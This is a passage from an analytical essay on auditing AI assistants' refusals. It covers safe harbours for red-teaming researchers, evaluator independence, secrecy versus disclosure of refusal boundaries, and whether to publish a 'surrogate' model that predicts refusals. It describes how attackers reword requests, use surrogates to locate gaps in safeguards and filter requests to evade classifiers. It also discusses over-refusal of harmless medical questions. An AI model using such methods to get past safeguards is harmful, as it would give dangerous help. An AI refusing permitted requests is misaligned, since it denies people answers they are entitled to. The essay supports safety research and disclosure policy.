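Even simple audits carry some risk for the researchers who run them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms and enforcement companies use to deter misuse also discourage good-faith safety research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same work, reports that AI companies often block such research with restrictive terms or suspend researchers who report flaws.

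Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). In return, researchers would protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says the protection would apply even when the findings exposed the company to criticism. The technical safe harbour would have saved all 12 accounts that the auditor in the earlier example lost by asking harmless medical questions. It would be harder to apply to someone searching for gaps, because their queries look like an attacker's until they report what they found.

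Later efforts have given researchers only partial protection. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reported in January that the security company HackerOne had published a standard for authorising good-faith tests of AI systems, but a researcher benefits only if the company under test adopts it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that the US Copyright Office did not exempt AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Security research has some legal protection, but bypassing a lock to study something else, such as bias, probably remains illegal. The ban affects auditors who try to get at a model's internals more than those who count refusals, because asking an assistant ordinary questions bypasses no lock.

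### Access and independence

A provider that grants access can also limit it, which may make the auditor less independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by over 100 people, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

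The current agreements meet these conditions only in part. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how redactions have affected its conclusions. Anthropic can also require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

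Critics object to limits on what evaluators can see as well as on what they can publish. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* cited Nightingale researchers as saying the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

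An auditor who counts refusals through ordinary accounts doesn't have to accept any of these terms on publication. Such counts can also help check the records a provider shows its evaluators. If those records showed the medical assistant refusing 5% of harmless questions, and an outside auditor found a rate of 10% on similar questions, the evaluators would have good reason to ask which records they hadn't seen.

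## Whether to publish a surrogate or keep the boundary secret

An auditor who has trained a surrogate has to decide who else may use it. Publishing it would let anyone check the auditor's predictions, but would also let attackers skip the flagged queries needed to train their own. The fourth premise is that no arrangement gives auditors the benefit of a surrogate without giving it to attackers too. Companies and governments have often gone further and argued that outsiders shouldn't know anything about how automated decisions work.

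### The argument for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that people get around rules they know, that secrecy keeps the rules unknown, and that the harm this prevents outweighs the lost accountability. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives examples of this argument. An FBI official said in an affidavit that discussing phone-tracking equipment in court would help suspects develop countermeasures. Reddit published its code but held back part of its voting system so that spammers couldn't exploit it.

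Cofone and Strandburg think the threat of gaming is overstated. People can game an algorithm only if it relies on proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about, and only if they can change those proxies. Even then, gaming may be harmless. For example, a borrower may start paying on time after learning that a lender rewards it, which makes them a better borrower.

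This objection is much weaker for refusals. A request's wording is a proxy for its danger. Attackers can reword a request with almost no effort, and the new version may be just as dangerous.

The claim that secrecy keeps the rules unknown is harder to defend. Soon after Fable 5's release, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* noted that examples of what triggered the model's cybersecurity and biology filters were already spreading online. To prevent this, a provider would have to hide the refusals themselves, as Anthropic briefly did for requests about building advanced AI. According to Anthropic's statement, which Willison reproduced, one benefit for users was that hidden safeguards could target requests more narrowly and so make very few mistakes.

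Cofone and Strandburg point out that defenders of secrecy rarely spell out how the harm it prevents compares with the accountability lost. Decision-makers may also prefer secrecy because it lets them avoid paying for an algorithm that is harder to game. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) likewise warns that worries about gaming and trade secrets can mask self-serving reasons. A provider that hid its boundary would hide its gaps from attackers, but also its false refusals from patients and regulators.

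### How secrecy can backfire

Secrecy can make decisions worse even by the decision-maker's own standards. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models a bank that approves or rejects loans with a classifier f. Applicants can change some of their details, such as how many credit cards they hold, without becoming any more likely to repay. The bank expects this and designs f to be accurate after those changes.

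If the bank publishes f, each applicant makes the cheapest change that secures approval, provided it is worth the cost. If the bank keeps f secret, applicants look at the details and outcomes of m earlier applicants, train their own estimate f̂, and adapt to that instead. In other words, they build a surrogate. Ghalme and colleagues define

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where err(f, f̂) is the share of decisions the bank gets wrong when applicants respond to their estimate, and err(f, f) is the share it gets wrong when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, secrecy has made the bank less accurate.

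Suppose applicants' credit scores are spread evenly between 500 and 800, and all and only those with at least 600 will repay. Anyone can use tricks to raise their score by up to 50 points, so the bank sets its cutoff at 650. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone who will repay can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff secret and applicants estimate it at 640. Those with scores from 600 to 640 raise them only to 640, and those between 640 and 650 do nothing because they expect approval. The bank rejects them all, although they would all have repaid. The applicants' surrogate is wrong about only 10 of the 300 points, or 3.3% of applicants, but it causes the bank to be wrong about 50, or 16.7%. If applicants instead estimated the cutoff at 660, only those between 600 and 610 would wrongly think approval was out of reach, so the price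 of opacity would be 3.3%.

The general condition concerns the set E of applicants whose outcome depends on whether the bank publishes its rule. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the bank approves all of them if it does and rejects all of them if it doesn't. Some of those rejections are correct, because a published rule lets some bad borrowers through. But secrecy can't correct more mistakes than the bank makes with a published rule, so the price of opacity is at least P(E) − 2 err(f, f), where P(E) is the share of applicants in E. The price must therefore be positive if

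P(E) > 2 err(f, f).

If the rule is wrong about 4% of applicants when published, keeping it secret is sure to hurt the bank once secrecy changes more than 8% of outcomes. Below 8%, secrecy may help or hurt, and Ghalme and colleagues found an example in which it helped.

They also simulated applicants gaming a lender's rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about four points even when they had 4,096. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who respond to a weighted average of a decision-maker's past rules. They proved that hiding the current rule can multiply mistakes by a factor on the order of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight people give each rule relative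 to the one that came after it. When γ is 0.9, that factor is about ten.

### Why attackers differ from loan applicants

In the bank example, secrecy does harm because good borrowers misjudge the cutoff and miss out on loans. The same kind of mistake makes secrecy useful against attackers, because when an attacker misjudges a refusal boundary and gets refused, the assistant has made the right decision.

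The bank could also allow for gaming by raising its cutoff, because it knew how far applicants could raise their scores. Providers try something similar. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose, so that a minor evasion gets an attacker only into the margin. But nobody knows how wide the margin has to be, since attackers can reword a request as much as they like. They can also try again after a refusal, whereas the bank's applicants got only one decision.

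The model fits honest users better. Suppose the medical assistant answers a question about a drug dose if the patient mentions a prescription. Patients who know this can mention theirs, but others may give up or reword the question in a way that doesn't help. If 9,900 of 10,000 requests come from honest users and 100 from attackers, and secrecy leads to the refusal of 198 honest users and 20 attackers who would otherwise have got answers, the price of opacity is

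(198 − 20) / 10,000 ≈ 1.8%.

Secrecy has made the assistant less accurate, but the accuracy formula treats a refused patient and a successful attacker as equally bad. Anyone who thinks the attacker's success is more than about ten times worse would still choose secrecy.

### What security researchers say about disclosure

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Advocates of openness often cite this principle, but it is advice about design and doesn't require anyone to publish known weaknesses. A refusal boundary has no equivalent of a key, which is small and easy to replace, so a provider can make an attacker's knowledge useless only by changing the boundary itself. To meet Kerckhoffs's standard, safeguards would have to withstand an attacker with a perfect surrogate,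 and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Publishing software code can help defenders more, because outsiders find flaws and suggest repairs, while publishing the layout of a military base mostly helps attackers. A surrogate looks more like the military case, because the provider can already test as many requests as it likes on the original system without risking an account. A list of specific gaps would be more useful to the provider than a model that predicts where gaps might be.

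Secrecy also works better for some defences than others. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft by Swire (2001), gives the example of a pit hidden under leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but later ones learn to walk around it unless the defender keeps moving it. A hidden camera can keep working because intruders don't learn where it is from being filmed. Refusals are like pits, since an attacker learns something about the boundary from each one. The systems that look for suspicious accounts are more like cameras, so a provider has a better case for keeping their details secret.

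When Aitel (2004) objected on a mailing list that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary, Swire replied that this isn't true when the software is on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access. Chat assistants fit that description if their providers close accounts quickly. Publishing a surrogate would remove this limit on attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing AI research helps attackers less if they could have found the information themselves, and helps defenders more if an effective fix exists and is easy to spread. They conclude that openness probably brings fewer security benefits in AI than in software, because much AI misuse exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, no software update could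 have stopped people from trusting familiar voices.

Refusal gaps are more like software flaws in this respect, and in one way easier to fix. *Aftershock* (2026) found that 39.3% of 201 combinations of a security flaw and an affected branch of Android's Linux kernel remained unpatched 30 days after a fix existed. By contrast, a provider that runs its own model can update it for every user at once. Developers of downloadable models can't update the copies people already have.

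### Whether reported gaps get fixed

Anthropic fixed one reported gap in less than three weeks. It released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and researchers at Amazon found a way to get cybersecurity help that the safeguards should have blocked. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The model was available again the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

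This is good evidence that a provider can fix a gap quickly, but few gaps will get this much attention. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. And the gap may not have helped attackers much, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a gap once they know about it, but researchers often have no good way to tell them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a serious gap involving chemical weapons to the company now called SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude such gaps from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Futurism describes two other researchers who contacted several developers about a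 gap. Some developers didn't reply, and others said it was outside the scope of their programmes.

There is much less evidence on whether fixes last. *JailMeter* (2026) found that known attack methods generally succeed less often on newer models. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, attributes improvements to targeted investment and adds that all the safeguards remain vulnerable. But these are general trends, and a model can become safer overall while an old gap reopens. Fixes for excessive refusals can fail this way, as Perplexity's did when the company compressed its retrained model.

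Outsiders can't easily check whether companies fix reported gaps, because Anthropic and OpenAI require confidentiality in their programmes that reward researchers for finding gaps involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. At Anthropic, this confidentiality applies even to gaps it has fixed. Its newer programme for cybersecurity gaps lets researchers publish once they have agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would pass reports to every affected company and publish how long each took to fix the gaps. Someone would also have to retest old gaps on each new version to find out whether the fixes last.

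*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full and limited disclosure of software flaws, and found that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. An auditor who finds a gap therefore has good reason to tell the provider first, so it can fix the gap, and the public later. False refusals don't need this delay, because an attacker gains little from learning that an assistant refuses a harmless question about painkillers.

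### What a policy reveals and what a surrogate reveals

A provider can publish its policy without helping attackers much. If the policy forbids help with building weapons, an attacker learns nothing they hadn't already guessed. The model and its classifiers rely on proxies to apply the policy, so an attacker can get past a classifier by finding a dangerous request that it misjudges, whereas complying with the policy would mean no longer asking for dangerous help.

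A surrogate copies the proxies, including their mistakes. Attackers would search its predictions for harmful requests that get answered, while auditors would search for harmless ones that get refused. An auditor may therefore be able to publish the refused harmless requests, which the public needs to know about, without publishing the answered harmful ones that attackers want.

### Five things an auditor could release

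| Release | What the public can check | What an attacker saves |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rates | How systems compare and whether they change | Little, beyond learning which system is weakest |
| Rates by category | Which topics and groups the refusals affect | Much of the search, if gaps cluster |
| Test requests with answers | The auditor's counts, by repeating the test | The whole search, for any listed gap still open |
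| Limited queries to the surrogate | Predictions for new questions | Some flagged queries, up to the limit |
| The surrogate itself | Predictions for any number of questions | All the training and most failed attempts |

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), 11.08% of responses to ordinary harmful prompts were unsafe across the systems tested, rising to 18.65% under attack. The benchmark also reports how much each system's rate changed. Attackers could use such overall rates to choose a target, but would still have to find a gap in its refusals. The public has to take the averages largely on trust and can easily misread them. The previous version found a much larger increase under attack, 19.8 percentage points, but the benchmark warns that the smaller increase in v1.0 doesn't show that models have become safer, because the systems, prompts, attacks and grading all changed.

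Rates by category are more useful to patients, who could learn that the medical assistant refuses two thirds of questions about drug doses and only about 2% of the rest. They may also help attackers. Suppose that 40 of the 50 gaps in the earlier example of 10,000 harmful requests are in one category of 500 requests. An attacker who knows the category rates would need about 13 tries to find a gap, compared with about 200 at random and 20 with the less accurate surrogate. An auditor could avoid giving attackers this help by publishing the rate of false refusals for each category but only an overall rate for gaps.

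Publishing test requests with the model's answers gives the public the strongest check, because anyone can send the same requests and compare. But a list of harmful requests would include some that the model fails to refuse, and an attacker could use each of those with a single query. The auditor could publish the harmless requests immediately and hold back the harmful ones until the provider has fixed the gaps. Even with the harmless list, the provider could correct only its answers to the published requests, so the auditor needs a second, unpublished set.

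Limited query access to the surrogate would let a patient group check questions that nobody has tested. In the earlier example, an attacker scored about 1,250 candidates on the surrogate for each success. A limit of 50 queries a day would stretch that to 25 days, but someone with 25 accounts would need only one day. An attacker could also copy the surrogate by querying it, and the assistant's provider would see none of those queries. Returning a verdict without a probability would make copying harder. The auditor could also block dangerous requests, but that filter would have its own boundary and gaps.

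Of these choices, only publishing the surrogate gives attackers a tool they can use to search for gaps indefinitely, and the auditor can't take it back. Of the criteria Anthropic proposes for judging how serious a gap is, a published surrogate would mainly affect how easily people can discover the gap. It would not change how much dangerous help the assistant can give after they find it.

AI researchers have faced similar decisions. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news, initially shared the larger versions of the model only with researchers who asked by email, and made them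 public several months later. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own models and that defenders needed to study the threat.

The argument that attackers could build their own surrogates applies to coarse ones, which cost less than $100. It is weaker for surrogates that need thousands of flagged queries, because those queries could get the attacker's accounts banned, a risk GPT-2's imitators didn't face. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publication matters most to people who can use a tool but couldn't have made it. They also report that when researchers used Grover's detector to filter text Grover had written, the remaining text was harder to detect, which is a reason not to release detectors freely. An attacker could filter requests with a refusal surrogate in much the same way.

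An auditor of false refusals could avoid most of these risks by training a small surrogate only on harmless questions and publishing it. Patients and regulators could use it to predict which harmless questions the assistant refuses, but it should be poor at finding gaps because its training data would include no harmful requests. Harmless data doesn't guarantee safety, since Mu and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both used it to build surrogates that helped attacks. But their surrogates learned to write answers like the target's, whereas this one would only predict whether the assistant refuses. Nobody has tested whether such a surrogate would help an attacker, but it is a plausible counterexample to the fourth premise.

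A surrogate for finding gaps needs tighter control. Vetted auditors could use it on the provider's premises and report the gaps they confirm, and the provider could release the test requests after fixing those gaps. This would keep the surrogate from attackers unless an attacker passed the vetting or stole a copy. But auditors on the premises could usually query the assistant itself without risking the loss of an account, so they would have little need for the surrogate.
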